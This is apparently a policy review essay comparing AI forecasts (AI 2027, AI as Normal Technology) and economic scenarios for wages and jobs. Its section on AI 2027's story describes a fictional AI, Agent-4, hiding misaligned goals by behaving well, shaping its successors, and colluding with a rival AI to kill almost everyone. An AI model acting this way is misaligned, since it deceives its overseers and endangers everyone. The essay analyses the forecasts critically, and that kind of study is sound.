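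The key quantity in the takeoff is the AI R&D progress multiplier, which AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines as how many times faster algorithms improve with AI than they would with human researchers alone. The forecasters estimate how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without extra computing power, then divide that time by the multiplier. If a step would take people four years, a multiplier of 2 cuts it to two years and a multiplier of 10 to about five months. Better AI raises the multiplier, so each step tends to go faster than the last.

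### From coding agents to superintelligence

The leading company is the fictional OpenBrain, with its rivals three to nine months behind. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. The company focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, and by early 2027 AI writes all its code. The superhuman coder arrives in March. By the middle of the year, according to the forum summary of *AI 2027*, AI does most of OpenBrain's research and the multiplier reaches 10. OpenBrain then builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

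OpenBrain keeps its best systems secret. Only the team that built Agent-2, the company's leaders and a few dozen US officials know what the system can do. China's government merges the country's AI projects in 2026 and invests heavily in computing power, but China remains behind, so its spies steal Agent-2. The US government responds by tightening security and supporting OpenBrain more closely, and both countries come to treat data centres as military assets.

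OpenBrain's employees gradually lose control of the work. The safety team tries to give Agent-3 good goals but cannot set them directly. Agent-4 is even harder to supervise. It has goals its makers do not share, and hides them by behaving well. When researchers find evidence of the deception, an employee leaks it to the press, causing a public outcry.

A committee of company leaders and government officials must now decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it because China is close behind. Agent-4 gains influence and helps design its successors. The American and Chinese AIs eventually strike a deal, and in mid-2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to slow down and investigate. OpenBrain confirms that Agent-4 is misaligned, shuts it down and builds more transparent systems. AI Futures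 Project's *Our first project* describes the result as utopia, "sort of".

The technology is the same in both endings at the moment of the vote, so the endings differ because of what a few people know and how much of their lead they think they can give up. A government using the story to plan would therefore want to know who sits on such a committee and whether safety researchers can reach it without going to the press.

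OpenBrain's large lead also matters because it gives the committee time. In reality, several companies were close together in the lead by early 2026. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a version in which two American rivals are only one month behind.

### How the authors grade themselves

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the story's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and expresses each result as a percentage of the predicted pace. At 50 percent, events take twice as long as predicted.

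OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months. By this simple measure, its valuation grew at 2 ÷ 6, or about 33 percent, of the predicted pace.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
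| Annualised revenue of the leading company, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that events had moved at 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace when they averaged by category, and they settled on roughly 65 percent. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but they considered those figures a worse guide. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, such as the arrival of personal-assistant agents that few people used.

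The choice of average moves the projected date of superintelligence by about 11 months. In the story, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, about 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace it would take 49 months and arrive in about May 2029, while at 84 percent it would take 38 months and arrive in about June 2028. Both estimates assume that every step slows by the same proportion. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after allowing for this, they put the whole takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

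In July 2026 they added a note that a preliminary look at newer data gave about 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. The increase may be partly because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor SWE-bench result. They also reported two clear misses: China had not merged its AI projects, and the survey they had chosen to measure how much the public cares about AI showed no increase.

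The strongest criticism of the grading concerns coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. Takeoff in *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, so uplift should matter more to the grade than data centres or valuations. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, pointed out that the forecasters' own February figures put uplift at only 17 percent of what they had predicted. One of them replied on the AI Futures Project blog that the grade was arguably too harsh. A METR experiment, published after *AI 2027*, had shown that AI helped programmers less in early 2025 than the forecast assumed. The starting estimate was therefore too high, which made real progress over the year look small. This explains the low grade, but it also means that *AI 2027* was wrong about its most important number when it was published.

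### How far the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates later and then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the old model in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier after coding agents improved faster than the group had expected.

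The milestone in these updates is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The November forecast uses a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
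|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Full coding automation | 2029 | early 2030s |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The uncertainty around the medians is large. In August, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and the same chance of arriving after October 2070.

A simple version of the August forecast shows where such dates come from. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part of the speed that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The added part must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

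**log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months**

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because AI also shortens the doubling time.

However, current uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated 4 on average, but people tend to overrate such gains. The same calculation puts the automated coder 38 months out, in October 2029, if the true uplift is 1.1, and in September 2027 if it is 4.

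The newest forecast came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers thought AI had caused most of the acceleration.

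In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined this with METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. The pace of progress had risen by 0.9 times its old level, and 80 percent of 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. In *AI 2027* that happens five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

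In the November update, all the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several of these methods use the same METR estimates or figures from Anthropic, so they provide weaker support than independent methods would.

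That evidence is also hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR depends on the company for access. The result covers one company and one index of test scores, which Anthropic compiles itself.

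Zvi Mowshowitz largely agrees with the direction of the update but thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50 percent. He argues that a plan is equally bad if it needs time beyond 2027 or if it depends on something decisive happening in 2027.

A forecaster who sees something he gave a 4 percent chance can reasonably change his forecast by a lot. But the surprise also suggests that his model was wrong, and adjusting a wrong model to fit the latest figure may not stop it from misleading him again. Lifland and colleagues say their search for the mistake is highly preliminary, and they published quickly because they thought the news was urgent. Their 2027 forecast is a serious warning from people who have thought about the question for years, but it deserves less confidence than the agreement among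 their methods suggests.

### Signs that favour this story over slower ones

How much AI speeds up AI research is the best sign for distinguishing *AI 2027* from slower futures, because the scenario's whole takeoff depends on that speedup. If independent researchers can replicate METR's finding at other companies, it matters more than another record test score.

Anthropic has also come to resemble OpenBrain in speeding up its work with internal models that it had not released. If more companies use their best AI mainly for their own research, outsiders will have less warning, and the models that the public can buy will be a worse guide to how far AI has advanced.

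Other parts of the story have not come true. China has not centralised its AI industry. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that Chinese models were about four months behind on one capability index, compared with six in the story, but suspected the true gap was larger. The update also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by mid-2026, because neither company was secure against current AI agents. It added that they might be better at protecting the models themselves, so theft is not necessarily easier than in the story.

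### Attacks on the models and the story

Critics of the original timelines model concentrated on the shape of its curve. On an ordinary exponential trend, the length of task that AI can complete takes the same time to double each time. The forecasters gave weight to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling is quicker than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

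**6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months**

The curve reaches infinity in five years whether AI can handle one-minute or one-hour tasks at the start, so that date depends much more on the curve's assumed shape than on the measurements.

The AI 2027 team accepted much of this criticism. Lifland revised the model in May 2025 and added an analysis of how much the superexponential assumption mattered. The team also admitted an error in a graph they had shared with the original forecast. Progress in METR's measurements was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the faulty graph. In August 2026 the team gave most weight to uplift instead of time horizons, partly because people disagree so much about the shape of the time-horizon trend.

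The first model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland had already chosen 2030 as his own estimate to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that co-wrote the timelines forecast, had expected practical obstacles to make the superhuman coder take about three times as long as the other forecasters predicted.

Bottlenecks could also limit the speed-up. If AI speeds up every part of research except tasks that make up 1 percent of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster, because people still take as long as before to do that 1 percent. Defenders can answer that a superhuman researcher must, by definition, be good at the hardest necessary task too. That answer keeps the high multipliers but makes the milestone harder to reach, so bottlenecks become a reason to expect later dates. METR reported no evidence of significant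 bottlenecks at Anthropic, where the speed-up is still far below OpenBrain's.

Others doubt that events outside the laboratory could move so fast. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, told the Guardian that AI would need many more practical skills to bring the scenario about, and that real-world inertia would delay complete change. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. The researchers who see AI as a normal technology develop the argument for slow diffusion much further.

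### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

*AI 2027* is persuasive partly because it is so specific, and every specific claim lowers the chance that the whole story will come true. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. The chance of all five is

**0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33**

Each step looks safe, but the story is twice as likely to fail as to come true.

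People often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared about discrimination as a student. About 85 percent of the participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. The combination cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

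Experts make the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland was, followed by the same break in relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, apparently because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. The mistake becomes less common when researchers ask how many people out of 100 fit each description. These experiments used descriptions of a few sentences, so they don't measure how strongly a story as long as *AI 2027* affects its readers.

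Lifland accepts the basic point. In the story, the AIs come to want, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any purpose. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he recalls giving this a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent, because an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict that any particular guess is probably wrong. If one of the five steps above had a 15 percent chance instead of 80, the chance of the whole story would fall from 33 percent to 6.

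But AI could also come to automate AI research in 2027 by many other paths. For example, China could fail to steal Agent-2, or three companies could share the lead. The chance of that outcome is the sum of the chances of all the paths to it, so it can be much higher than the chance of the one path *AI 2027* describes. Refuting a detail of the scenario therefore doesn't refute the forecast. Finding the details convincing is also no extra reason to believe the date.

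### When a forecast changes what it predicts

There is good evidence that influential people paid attention to *AI 2027*. US Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview about the AI arms race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting. Yoshua Bengio recommended it, and the European think tank CFG consulted its authors while building its own scenarios. None of this shows that any official or company made a different decision because of the story.

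The forecast could alter its own outcome if officials act on it. An official who fears that China will steal American AI might give the leading company more money and fewer rules, which would bring the race closer. Another might demand inspections, which would delay it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists this effect, which it calls reflexivity, among the limitations of current forecasting methods.

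Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that *AI 2027* was not a recommendation. Their later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, openly is one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list. The forecasts now include recommendations too. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and call for an industry-wide pause to prevent it, so their prediction will not come true if companies follow their advice.

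Since August 2026 the group has dealt with this by forecasting only what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That keeps the group's political hopes from influencing the dates, but it makes the forecasts harder to grade. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the model may have been wrong, or companies may have slowed down, and critics and defenders will each choose the explanation they prefer. The group could prevent some of that argument by also publishing dates now for a scenario in which developers pause for six months or a year. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts of this kind because they show decision-makers how much difference a policy would make.

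## AI as Normal Technology, the case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to become much more capable but still take decades to transform the economy. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. GO-Science's scenarios don't include such a future, so a department that wants to plan for one has to add it.

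Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In the long run, they expect AI to do most cognitive tasks, as machines already do most physical work. That would be transformative AI, but it would arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and people would stay in control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the median outcome and give no probabilities.

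*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes an exchange in which the AI 2027 team asked what the world would look like in 2027 and was told it would look much like 2025. The guide offers no scenarios for 2035 or 2045, arguing that political choices could still lead to radically different futures. Planners therefore get an explanation of why change is slow, but few dated events to test a plan against.

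### Why each stage takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress in AI into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, while diffusion across society may also require new laws and new ways of organising work. In a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example from programming. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, and early adopters use it to write simple apps. Extreme personalisation comes with diffusion, once society has adapted.

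Methods may improve quickly, though Narayanan and Kapoor see some limits here too. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. The case for slow change doesn't depend on these limits, because the later stages would hold back the effects of new methods even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Products take longer to develop where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed driving in harder conditions, which produced better data. That took more than two decades because, for safety, each round could be only a little more ambitious than the last. In office work, much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and privacy rules limit what it can share, so AI may have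 to learn some jobs separately in each sector or even each firm.

Exam results overstate how well language models can do professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but that exam rewards recall, which is a strength of language models. A lawyer preparing a court filing has to make judgements that have no single correct answer, and no exam measures those well.

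Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests counted cases that doctors had already spotted as successes. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

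Even where mistakes are cheap, people change their habits slowly. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, according to a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. But most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which is what one gets if AI makes each of those hours 25 percent more productive:

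**0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125% and 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%**

Institutions can be even slower to change. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

### Electrification as a precedent

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of research by the economic historian Paul David, reports that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and 3 percent of homes had electric light. Factories took about 40 years from the start of the electrical age to get half their mechanical power from electric motors.

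In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a central shaft, and the machines had to stand where belts could connect them to it. The first owners to replace the engine with a large electric motor gained little because they kept the same cramped layout. The gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the building around the flow of production. Narayanan and Kapoor add that firms had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers, and could only find out what worked by trying it. Productivity growth finally rose by about five percentage points between 1919 and 1929, and David linked the rise to the spread of the smaller motors.

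The precedent of electrification is good evidence that firms have to reorganise before a new technology pays off, but much weaker evidence about how long they will take. A forty-year delay would last until 2062 if counted from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, but would already be over if counted from the first neural networks in the 1950s. AI also runs on computers that firms already own, and unlike an electric motor it can help install itself, for instance by writing the code that connects it to a firm's records.

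*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but says this does not make AI a continuation of past technologies. This limited objection is sound, because the early part of a very fast takeoff would also look gradual.

AI researchers expect a long delay between capability and use. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of such questions can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, far less than the 69-year gap between these forecasts.

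### Users, revenue and actual use

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in two months is a sign of quick diffusion, as Convergence Analysis took it to be. In the guide, they object that the usual chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are useful only once other people join, and with Netflix, which required a subscription. The social app Threads grew at least as fast at first and then disappointed. ChatGPT apparently took about another year to reach 200 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day.

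That last figure is also evidence against slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically in August 2025. They take this as support for their view that companies succeed by improving products. But it also means that a company can remove a barrier for hundreds of millions of people with one update, without any of them learning a new habit.

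Surveys can overstate how much professionals rely on AI. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but that includes using it to transcribe dictated notes. The share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was about 12 percent in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

Revenue is stronger evidence of adoption than user counts, because customers rarely keep paying for something they don't use. The leading AI company's revenue, about $20 billion a year in late 2025, kept pace with the forecast in *AI 2027*. But even several times that revenue would be well under 1 percent of American output, which is about $30 trillion a year, so AI companies can grow extremely fast for years before the overall economy changes noticeably.

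The economy did not look very different in the spring of 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about the labour market, since growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. GO-Science's estimate that about one in four British firms used AI that year is consistent with this, but it doesn't measure how much those firms used it. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position in the essays listed in *At a glance*. One from June 2026 argues that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't, and one from August uses two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

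### What they advise

For governments, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means acting early so that shocks do less damage. They favour early-warning systems, duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. These are robust options because they would help whether or not AI turns out to be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to collect better evidence, for example by funding research on how criminals use AI, and to help useful AI spread. They think clear rules could build trust in AI, as an American law of 2000 did for online business by giving electronic signatures legal force.

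Other policies in "AI as Normal Technology" rely on its scenario of slow change being right. The paper recommends that regulators encourage competition and the release of open models, and acknowledges that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It advises going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course, but does not specify what evidence should prompt the change. A government following this advice would need to agree on a trigger before the models were released, because it could not recall them afterwards.

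"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people or organisations can have powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on open-weight models. The knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. If most applications depended on a few models, one flaw could expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Concentrating control also leaves fewer outside researchers able to study the systems.

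Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to trust AI with important tasks only after it has worked reliably on minor ones. Firms can limit its access to what a task requires, make its actions reversible and stop it automatically when something goes wrong. More and more jobs would then consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market will mostly reward such care, and point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise. They concede that the market did not reward care in social media, because tracing a social harm to a recommendation algorithm is much harder than tracing a crash to a car. AI used in hiring or news may well resemble social media more than cars in this respect.

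Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers should spend less effort on exam-style tests and more on trying products with professionals under realistic conditions. Their Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares AI agents, and they plan to turn it into a warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to change a field of work.

### Attackers do not wait for diffusion

Thompson accepted the economic argument but thought AI's unpredictable dangers might justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They state that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse. A criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, without the staff retraining and regulatory approval a hospital needs before it relies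 on AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" bases its case on misuse on the balance between attack and defence. For years, free software has found security flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders benefited because they could run it on their own systems first. In biology, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not AI helped the buyer. The paper argues that restrictions on models delay misuse by a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

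In 2025, "AI as Normal Technology" listed export controls on hardware among the nonproliferation policies that governments should reject. The May 2026 essay is more accommodating. It calls American controls on chip exports a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree, though of little use for keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. It also accepts that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

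The few months of delay that restrictions provide may be worth more than "AI as Normal Technology" allows. The paper acknowledges that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government is bad at the patient work across many agencies that resilience needs. If a government can use a three-month delay to repair the most exposed systems, the delay and the repairs support each other. If it can't, resilience won't protect those systems either, and restrictions may be the only defence it can put in place quickly.

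### What would change each side's mind

In July 2025, Kapoor and one of the AI 2027 authors attended a two-day workshop whose participants looked for firm disagreements about the near future but found none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both camps think AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. Both also agree that the world will not be normal at all if anyone builds and deploys such a system within a decade.

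Most current evidence is useless for choosing between *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*. Both sides thought AI might beat experts on almost every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028, so a record score is about equally likely under either view. Both also expected industries to hand tasks over to AI gradually before strong AGI, so the calm labour market of 2026 does little to refute *AI 2027*.

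Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with the AI 2027 team on many policies. Their joint essay calls for independent audits, published safety measures and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and opposes giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. It also says that a rapid, secret gain in capability inside one company would be dangerous. The two groups still differ on alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can contain a badly aligned system, while the AI 2027 team expects those controls to fail against superhuman AI.

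Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have failed if strong AGI is in use by about 2035. In the guide, they add that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it repeatedly improves its own design. They still don't think that would be enough for superintelligence, because a better design does not remove obstacles outside the laboratory. They also predict, more narrowly, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, or trained persuaders at getting people to act against their own interests. They concede that both predictions need more exact wording before anyone can grade them.

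Narayanan alone proposed an earlier test. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. There is no agreed standard for "fairly general", so his critics and defenders can each say the result supports them.

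The joint essay names no observation that would refute the AI 2027 team's view, but the team's forecasts show what kinds of evidence change it. They brought their dates forward in 2026 when coding agents improved and when METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A year earlier, they had agreed, "though only barely", that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that people would still do most jobs early that year. Their November 2026 forecasts predict much faster progress, so the two sides now agree on less.

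The two sides disagree most clearly about how soon AI will become reliable. In 2025, neither side would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. The AI 2027 team thought such failures would plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer. Faster AI research would be an earlier warning, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept it as decisive. A government that waits for a sign both sides accept may therefore have to wait until the 2030s.

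## Economic scenarios for jobs, wages and taxes

The pension and tax rules a finance ministry sets now will still be in force in the 2030s, so it has to plan before it knows how fast AI will change the economy. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), an article for the International Monetary Fund, gives economic policymakers three scenarios to plan for.

In the first, business as usual, AI automates some office work, and the people it displaces move into jobs that are on average more productive. In the second, AI advances over 20 years until it can do all human work, which is how Korinek defines AGI. In the third, AI reaches that point in five years. Korinek put the probability of each scenario above 10 percent. That justifies preparing for all three but is little help in deciding how much to spend on each, since any one of them could have a probability of almost 80 percent.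 By October 2024 he had shortened the fast scenario to three to five years, according to slides in JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024).

### From tasks to wages

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out how each scenario would affect output and wages. They divide jobs into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. They rank these tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, which differs from how hard people find them. Walking over rough ground takes a machine far more computation than adding up a spreadsheet, which takes almost none.

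At any moment, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and that limit rises exponentially. Below the limit, either capital (machines, including computers) or labour can do a task. Above it, only people can. If k is the capital and ℓ the labour assigned to a task, the amount done is

**y = k + ℓ below the limit, and y = ℓ above it**

The economy needs all the tasks, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little of another. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the total capital, L the total labour and A the level of productivity. Korinek and Suh's simulations set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one task can replace another, at 0.5. Output Y and the wage w are then

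**Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]**

**w = (Y/L)² × (1 − Φ)² ÷ A**

These formulas hold as long as labour is scarce, which requires

**K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)**

Once automation passes that point, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people work on tasks that machines can also do. Competition then pushes the wage down to A, which is what a unit of capital earns.

The table applies the formulas to Korinek and Suh's starting values (A = 0.5, K = 4.6 and L = 1) and keeps capital fixed.

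| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

Automation raises output by using plentiful machines for more tasks, which pushes wages up by making the remaining human work more valuable. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down by making each worker's labor less valuable. With this much capital, the second effect outweighs the first once machines can do about 58 percent of tasks.

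More capital can reverse the result. If the capital stock doubles by the time machines can do 70 percent of tasks, the wage is 2.19 instead of 1.17. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment.

### Whether some tasks stay out of reach

In the business-as-usual scenario, the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit. Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain. Output and wages grow by about 2 percent a year.

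Faster automation can raise wages more quickly, provided investment keeps up. In the long run, output and capital in the model grow at

**(A − ρ − δ) ÷ η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 18 percent a year**

where ρ is people's impatience to consume, δ the rate at which capital wears out, and η their preference for steady consumption. If machines take over less than 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow at twice the rate of automation. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but more slowly the faster automation goes. Above 18 percent, they fall to A and stay there. The 18 percent is many times the growth of any rich country today, so the model may be too optimistic about how much automation wages can withstand.

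In the two AGI scenarios, human tasks have a maximum complexity, and machines eventually reach it. The wage then falls to A no matter how much people save, a drop of 64 percent with the starting values in the table. In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before machines can do every task. In the five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years.

Korinek and Suh add a fourth scenario, in which machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse as in the five-year scenario, then start to recover around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make labour scarce again. For several years, a government could not tell from wages alone whether workers needed temporary or permanent support.

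People might also keep some jobs, such as priest and judge, for humans even when machines could do them. Enough of these "nostalgic" jobs would let wages keep growing after AGI. Natural resources could instead limit wage growth. If a tenth of income goes to resources in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

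The basic model has only one representative household, so it can't show who gains and loses. Korinek and Suh therefore also model workers with different skills. In that version, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers can earn more and more, while automation sharply reduces the value of most other people's work. The basic model also assumes that wages adjust until everyone has work, so it can't produce the mass unemployment in GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario.

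### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a Chicago Fed working paper, gives numbers for several scenarios, based on a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. Official and private forecasters usually assume about 2 percent in the medium term. The extra half point would make the economy about 5 percent larger after ten years, but annual growth would still be far below 18 percent.

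In a Forecasting Research Institute study, economists gave a 14 percent chance to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in 2025. The study's median forecast for 2050, as reported by HCAMag, is 59.2 percent if AI progress is slow, 57.0 if it is moderate and 55.0 if it is rapid. Much of the fall would happen anyway as the population ages.

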